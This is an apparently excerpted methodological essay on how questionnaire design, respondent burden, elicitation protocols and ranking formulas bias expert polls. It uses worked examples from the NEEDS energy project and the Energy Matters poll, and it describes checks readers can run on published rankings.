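The national figures from Survey II fit that explanation less well. In Switzerland, which supplied almost half the respondents, 25.4 per cent of energy suppliers and 23.1 per cent of regulators and other authorities responded, compared with 14.1 per cent of academics. People who worked in the energy industry were evidently willing to complete a long form. Academics dominated the Swiss sample mainly because they received about half the invitations. In Germany, academics received about 37 per cent of the invitations but supplied 63 per cent of the responses. Their response rate was 13.1 per cent, and the next highest was 9.5 per cent, among energy consumers.

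Some evidence from outside NEEDS also suggests that researchers cope better with this kind of task. *Conducting Online Expert panels* (a feasibility study of online discussion panels) includes a survey of 76 participants after they had finished. Researchers rated the online tool 5.4 out of 7 for ease of use, while practitioners rated it 4.1. Researchers were also more willing to take part again (5.8 against 4.9). The difference in ease of use supports the idea that a complicated form selects for academics, although the survey did not measure who had dropped out.

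Burden therefore probably added to the academic tilt in NEEDS, but the records do not show by how much. The publicly reported totals lack the most useful comparison, which is how many people in each group completed the background form but gave no weights. If academics and others had left at the same rate at that point, the difficulty of the website would not explain the tilt.

How much the tilt towards academics changed the average weights depends on how far their views differed from other people's. Reducing academics' share from 78 to 40 per cent would change an average by 0.38 times the gap between the groups. If academics gave the environment 10 percentage points more weight than others did, the tilt would have added 3.8 points. The lack of a strong link between profession and preferences in Survey III is weak evidence that the effect was smaller. Correcting the mix of professions would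 not remove any bias within each profession, where those who answered may have had different views from those who did not.

### When repetition helps

Repetition can bore respondents, as it did the energy specialist in Survey II, and it gives a topic extra weight if every answer counts towards the total. But an organiser can repeat a question to check how reliable the answers are, and count it only once.

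Suppose the Energy Matters organisers had asked participants to repeat ten of their 156 scores a few weeks later. If the differences between first and second answers had a standard deviation of 2 points, each single answer would contain random error of about 2 / √2, or 1.4 points. Averaging over 19 people and adding up 12 criteria would give an error of about 1.1 points in each technology's total, and 1.6 points in the difference between two totals. Nuclear power led natural gas by 2.0 points, so the same people might well have reversed the order on another day. Coal would still rank below both, because it trailed them by about 19 points or more. These figures are valid only if errors on different criteria are independent, and they don't include any difference between this panel and another.

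Mearns and Sornette checked consistency by correlating average scores on different criteria, but this cannot replace a test of whether a participant would give the same score again.

Averaging a person's two answers to the same question can also make an estimate more accurate. Edward Vul and Harold Pashler tested this with general-knowledge questions in *Measuring the Crowd Within* (2008). When people guessed again immediately, averaging their two guesses gave about a tenth of the benefit of asking a second person. When they guessed again after three weeks, the benefit rose to about a third, probably because they had forgotten their first answer.

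Averaging two guesses from the same person has limited benefit because the second guess repeats most of the person's misconceptions. Suppose the average squared error of a guess is 100, with 80 from the person's mistaken beliefs and 20 from variation between occasions. Averaging two guesses halves only the second part, so the error falls to 90. Averaging with an equally accurate person whose errors are independent would reduce it to 50. Recruiting another expert is therefore usually better, but a poll on a narrow subject may already include everyone who is qualified.

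A second question can also measure the same belief in a different way. Falconer and colleagues describe a method in which experts choose between bets, and the analyst infers from their choices how probable they think an event is. Building a whole probability distribution this way could take so many bets that it tires the expert, so they suggest using a few bets to check probabilities the expert has already stated. If an expert says an event has a 30 per cent chance but prefers a bet that makes sense only if the chance is above 50 per cent, the organiser can ask which answer the expert stands by.

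Delphi polls repeat whole questionnaires, but participants see the group's answers between rounds. Their answers may change because of new information or pressure to conform, so comparing rounds is not a clean test of reliability. Gargon and colleagues found no significant link between the number of rounds and the second-round response rate, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a drop of several percentage points for each additional round.

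Repeating a few questions adds little work. Asking for 10 of a poll's 156 scores again makes the form about 6 per cent longer, whereas comparing all the pairs would make it more than six times as long. Repeats work best after a delay and on options with close totals, where random error is most likely to change the order.

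## Which design practices reduce these biases?

Poll organisers can reduce some of these biases through design and can at least measure others, for example by repeating a few questions to measure random error. Bojke and colleagues found that guidelines offer plenty of advice on how to do this but little experimental evidence. Their own reference protocol for British health-care decisions therefore settles many points by applying nine principles, such as transparency and suitability for experts with little statistical training, and leaves other points open. It requires at least five experts, for instance, but lets the organiser either interview them or contact them remotely. Experiments support some of the practices below, comparisons of polls that happened to differ support others, and several are based only on custom.

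### Testing a draft

In a think-aloud pilot, a few people similar to the intended respondents answer a draft of the poll while saying what they are thinking. The organiser listens for unintended interpretations. If a tester in the Energy Matters poll had scored the cost of diesel power while talking about the high prices that backup generators charge, Mearns and Sornette could have rewritten the question before the poll began.

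Every guideline that Bojke and colleagues compared recommends a pilot, and they add that skipping it may lose time rather than save it. This advice comes from practical experience, not from experiments comparing piloted and unpiloted questionnaires.

Still, *Does the Elicitation Mode Matter?* (Cruickshank, 2018) gives examples of what a pilot might have caught. In the study, 73 American students answered 20 questions about campus life and popular culture, such as how long a library lift takes to reach the 23rd floor, some in an interview and others online. Only seven of the questions allowed a fair comparison between the two modes. In four others, the true value lay beyond the end of the scale on the online form. Another four asked for minutes where seconds would have been better, and the last five had incomplete data, partly because of software faults. Testers talking their way through the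 form would probably have complained about the units and run into the software faults. They might not have noticed that the scales were too short, because nobody knew the true values yet.

A small pilot reliably finds only common problems. If half of all respondents would misread a question, the chance that none of five testers misreads it is 0.5⁵, or 3 per cent. If only a fifth would misread it, the chance is 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent, which falls to 11 per cent with ten testers.

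The testers should also resemble the respondents. Grigore, Peters and colleagues (2016), in *A comparison of two methods for expert elicitation in health technology assessments*, tested their interview on colleagues at their own institute. One of the seven urologists and cancer specialists they then interviewed could not understand one of the answer formats, and the interviewer had to abandon it. Colleagues who study such methods are less likely to have that trouble.

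### One answer format and the same reference data

Grigore and colleagues tested whether the answer format changes the estimate by asking each specialist the same question in two formats, in random order. They asked what share of prostate cancer patients would become paraplegic if a side effect of treatment compressed their spinal cord. In the histogram format, specialists placed 20 crosses on a chart, with more crosses over the more likely values. In the hybrid format, they gave the lowest, highest and most likely values, a spreadsheet divided the range into four intervals, and they assigned a probability to each interval.

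The average estimate was 10 per cent with the histogram and 14 per cent with the hybrid. The difference did not affect the decision the estimates were for, because the drug cost more than £160,000 per year of healthy life gained under either format, and the health service normally pays £20,000 to £30,000. But it could reverse the order of two close options in a ranking if experts judged one with the histogram and the other with the hybrid. The evidence is thin, because only six of the 27 specialists invited completed both formats, and nobody knows the true share.

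Bojke and colleagues ran a larger set of experiments on a related choice, whether to fix ranges of values or probabilities. Accuracy differed little, but participants preferred fixed ranges. This seems to conflict with the surveys of AI researchers, in which a similar choice moved the forecast by 17 years. One difference is that everyone in the experiments had the same knowledge of the quantity, while the AI researchers were guessing about something nobody had observed. The protocol allows either method if the organisation uses it consistently.

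Researchers disagree about whether to give experts reference data. *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (Morgan, Wason and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 41 publications on clinical trials that used experts' estimates, often of how well a treatment works. Several research teams had sent their experts a dossier of earlier studies. Some researchers argue that a dossier makes experts feel they are taking a test and have to match the published results. Morgan and colleagues think training and dossiers are worth that risk, because experts otherwise consider only the evidence they happen to know. These arguments don't establish whether panels given a dossier make more accurate estimates than panels without one.

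The evidence against putting a starting figure in the answer box is stronger. Bojke and colleagues cite experiments in which even irrelevant numbers influenced people's estimates, and recommend removing all unnecessary preset values. The same effect may explain why most of the wind experts described earlier kept the default cost on the form. A reasonable compromise is to supply definitions, assumptions and past data but leave the answer box empty. The organiser should also supply the same kind of data for every option. If the form shows last year's cost for solar power but not for nuclear power, that figure will influence only the solar estimates.

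### Random order and random versions

Trials such as the one with surgeons and patients have shown that order can change who answers and how they answer, which supports randomizing it. Randomizing divides the effect of order among the options rather than removing it. Suppose the first option on a form gains 0.5 points because respondents have nothing to compare it with. If coal always comes first, it gets the whole 0.5, but if each of 13 options comes first for an equal share of respondents, each gains an average of 0.5 / 13, or about 0.04, and the effect doesn't change the ranking.

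Respondents can also be less accurate on early questions because they are still learning how to answer. Cruickshank put the question about the lift third for some students and eighteenth for others. In the online group, students who saw it late were more accurate, with an average error score of 3,451 against 4,926. In the interviews, position made almost no difference (2,884 late and 2,775 early). Both gaps could be due to chance, and a single question is weak evidence. But if people need time to learn an online tool, a practice question would help more than random order, which would only spread the early mistakes across the questions.

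Researchers discovered most of the framing effects described earlier by giving random groups different versions of a question. An organiser can do the same in a single poll to see how much the result depends on the wording. Two groups of 30 experts can detect a gap of about half a standard deviation, or 1 point if individual scores have a standard deviation of 2. A poll of 60 experts has room for only one or two such tests, so the organiser should test the wording most likely to favour one option and publish both rankings if they differ.

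### Dividing a long list among respondents

Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, know of no study that measured how the number of questions affects the quality of experts' estimates. They cite advice that 20 questions a day is reasonable, but note that other organisers have asked many more. Answering these questions is harder than giving a simple score, since experts usually have to give a range and their reasons.

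Matrix sampling avoids the problem by giving each respondent only part of the list. The main justification is that random groups of respondents should give similar averages, apart from chance. The 2023 survey of AI researchers applied the same principle on a small scale by giving each respondent one of three questions about human extinction.

An organiser who divides the list of questions among respondents should give each one a few criteria and all the options, because some people give higher scores than others. Suppose one expert scores everything 2 points higher than another. If the generous expert scores solar and wind power while the strict one scores coal and gas, solar and wind get 2 extra points because of who scored them. If the generous expert instead scores all four technologies on cost and the strict one scores them on deaths, all four gain equally.

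### Asking for a range before a best estimate

Asking for a range in separate steps is one of the best-tested ways to reduce overconfidence. Bojke and colleagues describe an experiment in which students who gave a lowest, a highest and a middle value separately were less overconfident than students who gave a single range they were 80 per cent sure of. Naming each end of the range separately makes people think of reasons why the answer might be low and why it might be high. In a study of epidemiologists and ecologists, ranges became wider still when the experts also estimated the chance that their range contained the truth and could then adjust the range.

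The evidence for the order of the steps is weaker. The usual advice is to ask for the low and high values first, so that the middle value does not become an anchor. But there is some evidence that a middle value people produce themselves biases their answers less than a figure someone else supplies.

People remain very overconfident even when questions are well designed. In Cruickshank's study, students gave their extremes before their middle values, and the interviewers asked what might push the answer outside the range. Their ranges should have missed the true value 10 per cent of the time, but missed it 56 per cent of the time in interviews and 61 per cent online. Bojke and colleagues report that warning people that their ranges are probably too narrow does little good. Teaching them specific ways to widen a range works better. A course that taught such methods reduced overconfidence among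 petroleum engineering students but did not stop them from anchoring.

Wider ranges show readers how uncertain a ranking is, but they may not change the order. If the organiser ranks options by their middle estimates, asking for a range affects the order only if thinking about the extremes leads experts to change those estimates. Hanea and colleagues consider that idea sensible but not tested enough, at least for the probability of one-off events. Asking for three numbers instead of one also triples the work, so it makes more sense for quantities such as cost than for scores out of ten.

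### Private answers, discussion and revision

Structured protocols differ mainly in what happens after experts give their first answers. In the table, a distribution is a curve showing how probable each possible value is.

| Protocol | First answers | Contact between experts | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHELF (Sheffield Elicitation Framework) | Private | Discussion led by a facilitator | The group agrees on one distribution |
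| IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) | Private | Experts see and discuss one another's answers | Each expert answers again in private, and the organiser averages the answers |
| Cooke's classical model | Private | None after answering | The organiser weights the first answers by each expert's performance on calibration questions |

All three begin with private answers, so that nobody simply defers to a senior or forceful colleague. The Energy Matters poll, by contrast, published scores in a comments section while it was still running.

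The evidence on discussion is encouraging but limited. Hanea and colleagues, two of whom have published work using the IDEA protocol, report experiments in which discussion usually improved the group's estimates. Experts tended to stay close to their first answers and to move only when they heard a good reason. For SHELF, they cite a preliminary study in which the group's joint answer was better than the first answers of its three members. They know of no experiment large enough to show which protocol is best. Without that evidence, researchers have followed custom, and over half of the publications in Morgan and colleagues' review used some form of SHELF.

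Discussion can also make a panel less accurate because, as Bojke and colleagues warn, the best experts may revise their answers too. Suppose the truth is 100, four experts say 70 and one says 100, for an average of 76. If the fifth expert sees the other numbers and moves to 80, the average falls to 72. If the fifth expert instead stays at 100, explains why, and persuades two of the others to say 90, the average rises to 84. The organiser should circulate reasons along with the numbers.

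Before experts revise their answers, the organiser can show them the group's estimates for one criterion at a time, without the current ranking. This lets them correct mistakes with less opportunity to steer the result. NEEDS respondents saw the resulting ranking, so they could have steered it. Keeping the answers from both rounds lets the organiser check whether the changes all helped the same option.

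### Calibration questions with known answers

Pollsters can use calibration questions, the seed questions described earlier, to weight experts' answers as well as to reveal errors. Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts whose ranges contain the truth about as often as they should and are narrow enough to be informative.

One or two questions are not enough to separate good experts from lucky ones. Suppose a careful expert's 90 per cent ranges contain the truth 90 per cent of the time, and an overconfident expert's only half the time. On a single question, the overconfident expert still has an even chance of giving a range that contains the truth. On ten questions, the careful expert has about a 1 per cent chance of missing four or more, while the overconfident expert has an 83 per cent chance. Bojke and colleagues repeat the usual recommendation of at least ten questions, and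 note that tests of this weighting in health care had used four or fewer.

Grigore and colleagues used only one question to weight their experts, to avoid tiring them. With the histogram format, two of the six experts together received more than 90 per cent of the weight, and those two gave opposite answers to the main question. With the hybrid format, the weights were much more even, so an expert's influence on the result depended on the format of a single question.

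The evidence for weighting experts comes mostly from past panels. Researchers can set the weights using some of a panel's calibration questions and test them on the rest. When Abigail Colson and Roger Cooke did this for 33 panels, the weighted average beat the equal-weighted one in 26. Cooke devised the method, so he was not a neutral judge, but the calibration questions for every panel had recorded answers. Those questions resemble one another more closely than they resemble a question about 2050, so the weights may perform less well on the questions that matter.

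An organiser who weights all experts equally can still learn from calibration questions by asking at least one about each option. If a panel overestimates last year's cost of solar power by a third but gets the cost of gas right, its forecasts are probably biased against solar power too. Questions on general energy statistics would not show this.

### Interviews or an online form?

Interviews let experts ask what a question means, and let the interviewer challenge a hasty answer. *Quantifying the effects of expert selection and elicitation design on experts’ confidence* (Nemet, Anadon and Verdolini) compared 16 polls in which 169 experts forecast the cost of nuclear power, biofuels, bioelectricity, solar power or carbon capture in 2030. Some polls used interviews, others the post or the internet. Most experts gave a low, a middle and a high cost, defined as in the wind surveys. The researchers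 divided the gap between the high and low costs by the middle estimate, then allowed for differences in technology, region, type of employer and assumed research funding.

Experts gave ranges that were on average 33 per cent wider in interviews than in online and postal polls, even though nearly all of those polls had tried to reduce overconfidence, some with training modules and interactive charts. The extra width came from lower best-case costs, not higher worst-case ones. For example, if an expert's best-case, middle and worst-case costs in an online poll were $40, $60 and $90 per megawatt-hour, widening the range by a third only at the low end would lower the best case to about $23. If an organiser interviewed solar experts but sent nuclear experts a web form, solar power could appear to have more potential for that reason alone.

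This is a field comparison, so the polls may have differed in ways the researchers could not account for. For example, Nemet and colleagues suggest that experts who make time for an interview may be more open-minded about what could happen. The researchers also could not check whether wider ranges were more accurate, because the 2030 costs were not yet known. Wider ranges are probably an improvement, because experts' ranges are usually too narrow.

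Cruickshank's experiment came closer to isolating the effect of the interview because it assigned volunteers alternately to an interview (39 people) or an online form (34 people). On the seven comparable questions, the ranges were almost equally wide (85 per cent of the middle estimate in interviews and 86 per cent online), and overall accuracy was about the same. The groups' average middle estimates differed by a statistically significant amount on two questions. The interviews were closer to the truth on one, and the online form was closer on the other.

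The online form compares less well with interviews if its design faults are counted. On the eight questions with short scales or unsuitable units, interviewed students were more accurate because they chose their own scales and units. Cruickshank excluded those questions, which is right for comparing interviews with a well-designed form. But organisers do make such mistakes, and an interview lets respondents work around them. The participants were also students answering questions about student life, so specialists forecasting decades ahead might benefit more from an interviewer.

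A small British trial randomly assigned 18 family doctors to complete a spreadsheet either in a meeting with a facilitator or alone, by email. They estimated how many of 100 patients with alcohol-related liver disease would stop or cut down on drinking after a doctor's advice. All eight in the meeting group finished, as did seven of the ten in the email group, after between three and eleven reminders. The combined estimates were similar, at 39 patients for the meeting group and 36 for the email group. Unlike the energy experts, the email group gave wider ranges on average, but with 15 completed forms that difference could easily be chance. The true number was unknown, so the trial could not show which group was more accurate.

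Most of the publications that Morgan and colleagues reviewed still preferred interviews or other live contact, mainly so that experts could ask for clarification. That preference is reasonable, but interviews can be slow to arrange. Grigore and colleagues' interviews lasted 28 minutes on average, and the typical one took place 98 days after the first invitation. Morgan and colleagues also advise against letting each expert choose between an interview and an online form, because the answers may then differ in reliability. The organiser can avoid most of the risk by using the same method for everyone and spending the interview time on the pilot instead.

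### Redesigning a poll with 936 cells

An organiser who wants experts to score 26 technologies on 36 criteria would be asking for 936 scores, the number Mearns and Sornette believed NEEDS respondents had faced. The organiser should first calculate scores for every criterion with a measurable answer, such as carbon dioxide emissions. NEEDS had to ask social experts about 11 of its 36 indicators. If the organiser also has 11 criteria that need judgement and merges two that overlap, experts have 10 criteria to judge, which requires 260 scores.

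With 60 experts, the organiser could ask for an average of 65 scores each instead of 260. Half the experts would score all 26 technologies on two criteria (52 scores), and the other half would use three (78 scores). That makes 3,900 scores in all, or 15 for each technology on each criterion. At ten seconds a score, the average expert would need about 11 minutes instead of 43.

If individual scores in a cell have a standard deviation of 2 points, the average of 15 scores has a standard error (its typical distance from the average a huge panel would give) of 2 / √15, or 0.52. If all 60 experts scored everything, the standard error would be 2 / √60, or 0.26. Dividing the work therefore doubles the random error in each cell. The effect on the totals depends on whether an expert's errors on different criteria are independent.

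Suppose experts who like a technology tend to score it a little too high on every criterion, and this general liking accounts for a quarter of the variance in each cell. More scores from the same person then help less, because those scores share the same error. The table shows the standard error of a technology's total over the 10 criteria, on a scale from 10 to 100.

| Design | Scores per cell | Error in total, independent errors | Error in total, with general liking |
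|---|---|---|---|
| 60 experts score all 260 cells | 60 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 60 experts score 65 cells each | 15 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 15 experts score all 260 cells | 15 | 1.6 | 2.9 |

The last two designs both collect 3,900 scores. If general liking affects the scores, collecting them from 60 people is clearly better than collecting them from 15, because more people's likings average out. On that assumption, the divided poll is as precise as one in which 35 experts complete the whole grid.

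If all 60 experts would complete the whole grid carefully, they should do so. With independent errors, two totals then need to differ by only about 2.3 points to rule out chance, compared with 4.5 points in the divided poll. But if the long form drives away more than about 25 experts, the divided poll is at least as precise when general liking affects the ratings. With independent errors, the long form would have to drive away 45 experts before the divided poll matched its precision.

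The stronger reason to divide the grid is that tired answers cause bias. If a quarter of the experts give every technology a 5 on a late criterion, a true gap of 3 points shrinks by 0.75, however many experts take part. The random error in such a gap in the divided poll is about the same size (0.73). The organiser can calculate and publish that error, but can't calculate the effect of fatigue from one poll in which everyone answers the questions in the same order.

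Dividing the grid means that no expert scores all the criteria, so the organiser cannot compute a ranking for each person or find a small group with a different view, as NEEDS did when it separated 11 people from the other 148. Each pair of criteria would also have only two or three experts, too few to check whether individuals scored everything according to one impression. To recover some of this information, the organiser can ask all 60 experts, or a separate panel of people affected by the decision, to weight the 10 criteria.

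The time saved leaves room for some of the other practices. Adding ten weights, ten calibration questions with a low, a high and a middle answer each, and six repeated scores brings the form to 111 answers, still fewer than half of 260. The organiser can also randomise the order of the technologies and test two versions of the most doubtful question.

If several technologies finish too close to separate, a short second round can concentrate on them. Suppose five technologies are in contention, making 50 cells, and 30 of the experts return to score them on five criteria they have not yet judged. Their 750 new scores double the number in each cell to 30 and cut the standard error from 0.52 to 0.37. The organiser should decide before the first round how close the totals must be to trigger a second. Otherwise, it is tempting to collect more scores only when a technology they do not favour is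 leading.

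## How can a reader test whether a published ranking depends on the questionnaire?

Readers who cannot rerun a poll can often recalculate its ranking. Each check below changes one choice the organisers made, such as a weight or a formula, to see whether the options stay in the same order. The checks show which positions in a ranking depend on choices that other organisers could reasonably have made differently. They cannot reveal a bias that affected every answer, such as slanted wording, because they reuse the same answers.

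### Change the weights

Mearns and Sornette tested the ranking from the Energy Matters poll by multiplying the scores by the participants' weights of 1, 2 or 5. When they used the mean weight for each criterion, the 13 technologies moved by a total of 4 places, because gas swapped with hydroelectric power and wave power swapped with solar panels. When they used the most common weight for each criterion, the total was 10 places, and solar panels rose from eleventh to ninth. The largest possible total is 84, and shuffling the list at random would give 56 on average, so the ranking seems stable.

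However, this test is weak because averaging the weights hides disagreement between participants. If half of them give carbon dioxide a 5 and cost a 1, and the other half do the reverse, both criteria get a mean weight of 3, although the two halves might rank the technologies very differently. The participants also chose their weights nine days after scoring the last technology, when they knew which criteria favoured which options.

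Overlapping criteria weaken the test further, because moving weight between them has little effect. Coal beat solar panels by 6.5 points on costs to the grid and by 5.1 on benefits to the grid. These leads add up to 37.6 points with weights of 5 and 1, and to 32.0 with weights of 1 and 5.

The weighting scale also limited how much the ranking could change. In the pilot, weights of 1, 2 or 3 left the order unchanged. Mearns and Sornette chose 1, 2 or 5 as a compromise, which ruled out the lopsided weights people had given when they could divide 100 points freely.

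A reader can calculate how much weight a criterion would need to reverse a result, without relying on the respondents' weights. If all other criteria keep a weight of 1, this break-even weight is 1 + (the leader's advantage in the total) / (the trailing option's advantage on that criterion). The table applies this to carbon dioxide.

| Result in the poll | Lead in the total | Wind's advantage on carbon dioxide | Break-even weight for carbon dioxide |
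|---|---|---|---|
| Gas beats wind | 32.6 | 2.3 | 15.2 |
| Coal beats wind | 13.9 | 7.0 | 3.0 |

Gas beats wind at every weight for carbon dioxide that the 1-2-5 scale allowed. Someone dividing 100 points among the criteria would have to put 58 on carbon dioxide to reverse that result. Coal's lead over wind is much easier to reverse. A weight of 5 for carbon dioxide is enough, and a weight of 2 for each of fatalities, chronic illness, environmental costs and carbon dioxide puts wind ahead by 4.3 points. The participants' average weights did not put wind ahead of coal, but many other people's weights would.

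### Leave out one criterion

On a scale from 1 to 10, a single criterion can separate two options by at most 9 points, so removing it cannot reverse a lead of more than 9. A reader can therefore test much of the Energy Matters ranking from the totals alone. Third-placed hydroelectric power is 10.0 points ahead of geothermal power, and sixth-placed coal is 10.6 points ahead of solar thermal power, so Mearns and Sornette's division of the technologies into three leaders, three runners-up and seven stragglers survives the removal of any one criterion. The order within each group might change, since, for example, only 2.3 points separate the three leaders.

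Comparisons on fewer criteria are easier to reverse. For example, gas narrowly beats wind on the five health and environment criteria. The table shows the results of that comparison with one criterion left out at a time (lower is better).

| Criterion left out | Wind | Gas | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.1 | 18.5 | Gas |
| Fatalities | 16.5 | 14.9 | Gas |
| Chronic illness | 17.6 | 15.6 | Gas |
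| Environmental costs | 15.5 | 14.5 | Gas |
| Carbon dioxide | 17.3 | 13.4 | Gas |
| Land footprint | 13.5 | 15.6 | Wind |

Gas wins only because of land footprint, on which wind scored 6.6 and gas 2.9. The criterion may still be fair, but anyone who cites this result should be able to defend how participants scored land use.

When several criteria overlap, removing one leaves others that measure much the same thing, so a reader should also test the ranking with the whole group removed or merged, as an earlier section did with the two grid criteria.

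### Change the formula

NEEDS compared its ranking formula with a plain weighted sum, using the same data and weights. In the NEEDS formula, each indicator contributes its weight multiplied by the gap between two technologies' scores and by the sum of their penalty factors, which are 0.1 for the best score, 0.32 for a score of 0.5 and 1 for the worst.

Schenler and colleagues illustrate this with an indicator that has a weight of 0.8. If one technology scores 1 and the other 0.5, the first gains 0.8 × 0.5 × (0.1 + 0.32), or 0.17. If the scores are 0.5 and 0, the gap is the same size but the gain is 0.8 × 0.5 × (0.32 + 1), or 0.53. A weighted sum would give 0.40 in both cases. The figures printed in the NEEDS report are −0.124 and −0.272, which would mean the better technology loses points. The printed calculation drops a minus sign and contains a subtraction error. The software may still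 have been correct, and readers could have checked it if the project had published its code.

The designers chose the strength of the penalty, and a reader can vary it by replacing the 10 in 10^(−r), the penalty factor for a score of r. With 4, a gap at the bottom of the scale would count twice as much as an equal gap at the top, instead of about three times. With 1, the ranking would be the same as under a weighted sum. Trying several values would show how strong the penalty has to be before nuclear power drops down the list.

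Schenler and colleagues published only the two ends of that range. Nuclear reactors, offshore wind, and coal plants that capture their carbon dioxide all did better under the weighted sum. Solar technologies did well under both formulas, so their high position does not depend on the penalty.

The team chose the formula in a blind test, though not quite unanimously. Among other things, they judged how well each formula reproduced the rankings they expected from various sets of preferences. Hiding the formulas' names stopped the testers from favouring a familiar method, but not from favouring one that matched their expectations.

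In *Requirement Analysis and Implementation of Multicriteria Analysis in the NEEDS Project* (2009), Makowski, Granat and colleagues, who built the software, report that they developed more than 30 methods but gave respondents only one. When they compared methods after the survey, several usually picked the same best technology for a given person, but the researchers were less confident about the lower places. They warn that small changes in preferences can produce rather different rankings, and say the analysis could not provide reliable ones. They suggested looking instead for "stable" technologies, which do about equally well under most preferences, and "jumping" ones, which small changes in preferences can make good or bad. In NEEDS, nuclear power behaved like a jumping technology and solar power like a stable one.

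A reader can also vary the method used to convert scores to a common scale. Cabral and Schachner (2025) write in *Addressing Methodological Sensitivity in MCDM with a Systematic Pipeline Approach* that this choice can alter 20 to 40 per cent of final rankings. Their free software tries every combination of methods, though they demonstrate it on cryptocurrencies, not on a poll.

Organisers can report such a check themselves, as the *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026) does for its scores of countries' use of artificial intelligence. Its methodology describes recalculating the ranking with seven ways of converting the scores, three sets of weights and two kinds of average, for a total of 42 combinations. It adds two rankings that use the Borda method, which gives each option points for its place on each criterion and ignores the size of the gaps between scores. On the five health and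 environment criteria in the Energy Matters poll, the Borda method would turn gas's win over wind into a tie, because each is better on two criteria and they score the same on fatalities.

### Remove an option

Some formulas can reorder two options when a third one changes or disappears. *Closing a 17-Year Gap* (2025) provides free software that runs Wang and Triantaphyllou's 2008 tests for this problem. One test checks whether the best option stays best. Another compares options two at a time and checks that if A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. The NEEDS formula does not guarantee this, but Schenler and colleagues checked their data and found no violations.

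The lists for the four NEEDS countries differed in length, which caused a simpler problem. The French list had 26 technologies, the German 25, the Italian 21 and the Swiss 19, and the project averaged each technology's rank over all respondents. Last place therefore counted as 26 for a respondent assigned to France but as 19 for one assigned to Switzerland. Lignite plants appeared only on the two longest lists, so they could get a worse average rank than hard coal plants that did equally badly. A lignite plant had the worst average rank, 20.5. Dividing each rank by the length of its list would remove most of this effect.

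### Remove an expert, or redraw the panel

A close result may depend on one person. If all 19 Energy Matters participants scored both gas and hydroelectric power, gas's lead of 0.3 points adds up to 19 × 0.3 = 5.7 points across the panel. One participant who scored hydroelectric power 6 points worse than gas in total, or half a point per criterion, would account for the whole lead. Nuclear power's lead of 2.0 points over gas adds up to 38 points, so one person would need a much more extreme opinion to account for it.

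Readers will want to check first how much the organisers' own answers affect the ranking. Schenler and colleagues mention that members of the NEEDS survey team gave their own final preferences after testing the software extensively. The list of Energy Matters participants includes a French professor of physics, economics and risk who lives in Switzerland, a description that would fit Sornette. Organisers can reasonably take part, but readers should be able to see the ranking without their answers.

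Resampling extends this check to the whole panel. The reader draws a new panel of the same size at random from the original respondents, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and recalculates the ranking. After many draws, the places that an option occupied in, say, the middle 90 per cent of them form its rank interval. Here is a small invented example, in which a higher total is better:

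| | Option A | Option B | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 70 | 60 | 40 |
| Expert 2 | 62 | 60 | 45 |
| Expert 3 | 54 | 60 | 44 |
| Average | 62 | 60 | 43 |

Drawing three experts with replacement from a panel of three gives 27 equally likely panels. A averages 64.7 and wins when expert 1 is drawn twice and expert 3 once, but averages 59.3 and loses to B when expert 3 is drawn twice and expert 1 once. A wins in 17 of the 27 panels and B in 10, while C always comes last. The report could therefore state that C is third but that the order of A and B is uncertain. A real panel of 19 has too many combinations to list, so a computer would draw a few thousand at random.

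A bootstrap needs to resample whole respondents, with all their scores, because someone who likes a technology may score it well on many criteria. The resulting interval reflects only chance variation in who took part among people like the respondents. Nineteen readers of one blog could give very narrow intervals and still differ from other experts.

The best recent evidence on how losing an expert affects a panel's combined forecast comes from studies that used Cooke's classical model. In her bachelor's thesis, *Cooke's Classical Model*, De Nooy (2025) removed each expert in turn from 49 past studies with between 4 and 48 experts. Each time, she recalculated the combined forecast's calibration score, which measures how well it fits the known answers. The scores were stable in studies with about 21 or more experts when the forecast used performance weights, and about 32 or more when it used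 equal weights. Removing calibration questions one at a time gave a less clear pattern.

These thresholds should not be used as a minimum panel size for a ranking. Few of the studies were that large, and a calibration score can jump even when the forecast hardly changes. In an example from the thesis, two experts give almost identical answers to ten questions, but one scores 0.39 and the other 0.83. Performance weighting may also seem more stable because it gives some experts almost no weight, so removing them changes little.

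### Look for copying

The Energy Matters averages settled after about five public entries, a pattern that either agreement or copying could produce. Part of the settling is arithmetic, because a new score has less effect on a running average as scores accumulate. A sixth score that is 3 points from the average of the first five moves the average by 0.5 points, while a nineteenth score equally far from the average moves it by only 0.16.

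A better test is to measure how far each new score falls from the average of the earlier ones. If people score independently, the average squared distance should fall by only about 12 per cent between the sixth participant and the nineteenth, because the earlier average becomes more precise. A much larger fall would suggest that the scores later participants had read influenced their own. They may have had good reason to be influenced, since some participants explained their scores in the comments, but the panel would still contain fewer than 19 independent opinions.

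This test needs the individual scores in the order people posted them. The blog was still online when Mearns and Sornette wrote their paper, so a patient reader could have collected the scores from the comments.

### Look at what respondents saw

Makowski and colleagues defend letting NEEDS respondents adjust their weights after seeing the ranking, and their argument is stronger than the argument that people learn from the ranking. They point out that respondents cannot foresee what their weights will do, because a large change may have no effect while a tiny one reorders the list. Someone surprised by the result has to change either their weights or their expectation, and a fixed questionnaire doesn't let them do either. People's priorities also depend on the options available. For example, they care more about saving money when the options are expensive, so they may not be able to set a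 sensible weight for cost until they have seen a result.

Mearns and Sornette object that people could steer the result. They also argue that the answers stop being separate judgements when people adjust each one to suit the final ranking. They would have preferred respondents to answer each question separately and the designers to do the analysis.

Some respondents may have changed their weights because they were learning, and others to steer the result towards a favourite technology. The pattern of changes could help to tell them apart. A supporter of solar power who is steering will raise the weight of uranium use and lower the weight of availability, although the two have little to do with each other. Changes made by someone who is learning should favour one technology less consistently. The number of attempts is also informative. Schenler and colleagues counted the default settings as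 everyone's first attempt and report that 93 per cent of participants made 11 or fewer. Those who made only two never adjusted their own weights after seeing the resulting ranking, so a reader with the data could calculate their ranking separately.

The software's user guide could also have affected the result, because it recommended giving more weight to the indicators on which the current winner did worst. This advice always works against whichever technology is in the lead, although in principle it applies equally to all of them.

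The default settings need a separate check. The 37 participants who gave environment, economy and society equal weight may have left the buttons at "average", and others may have done the same lower in the tree of criteria. For five headings, including society and perceived accident risk, the boxes in the project's chart shrank to a line, which means at least half of the participants had the same button selected. Two participants gave all their weight to society and then weighted everything within it equally.

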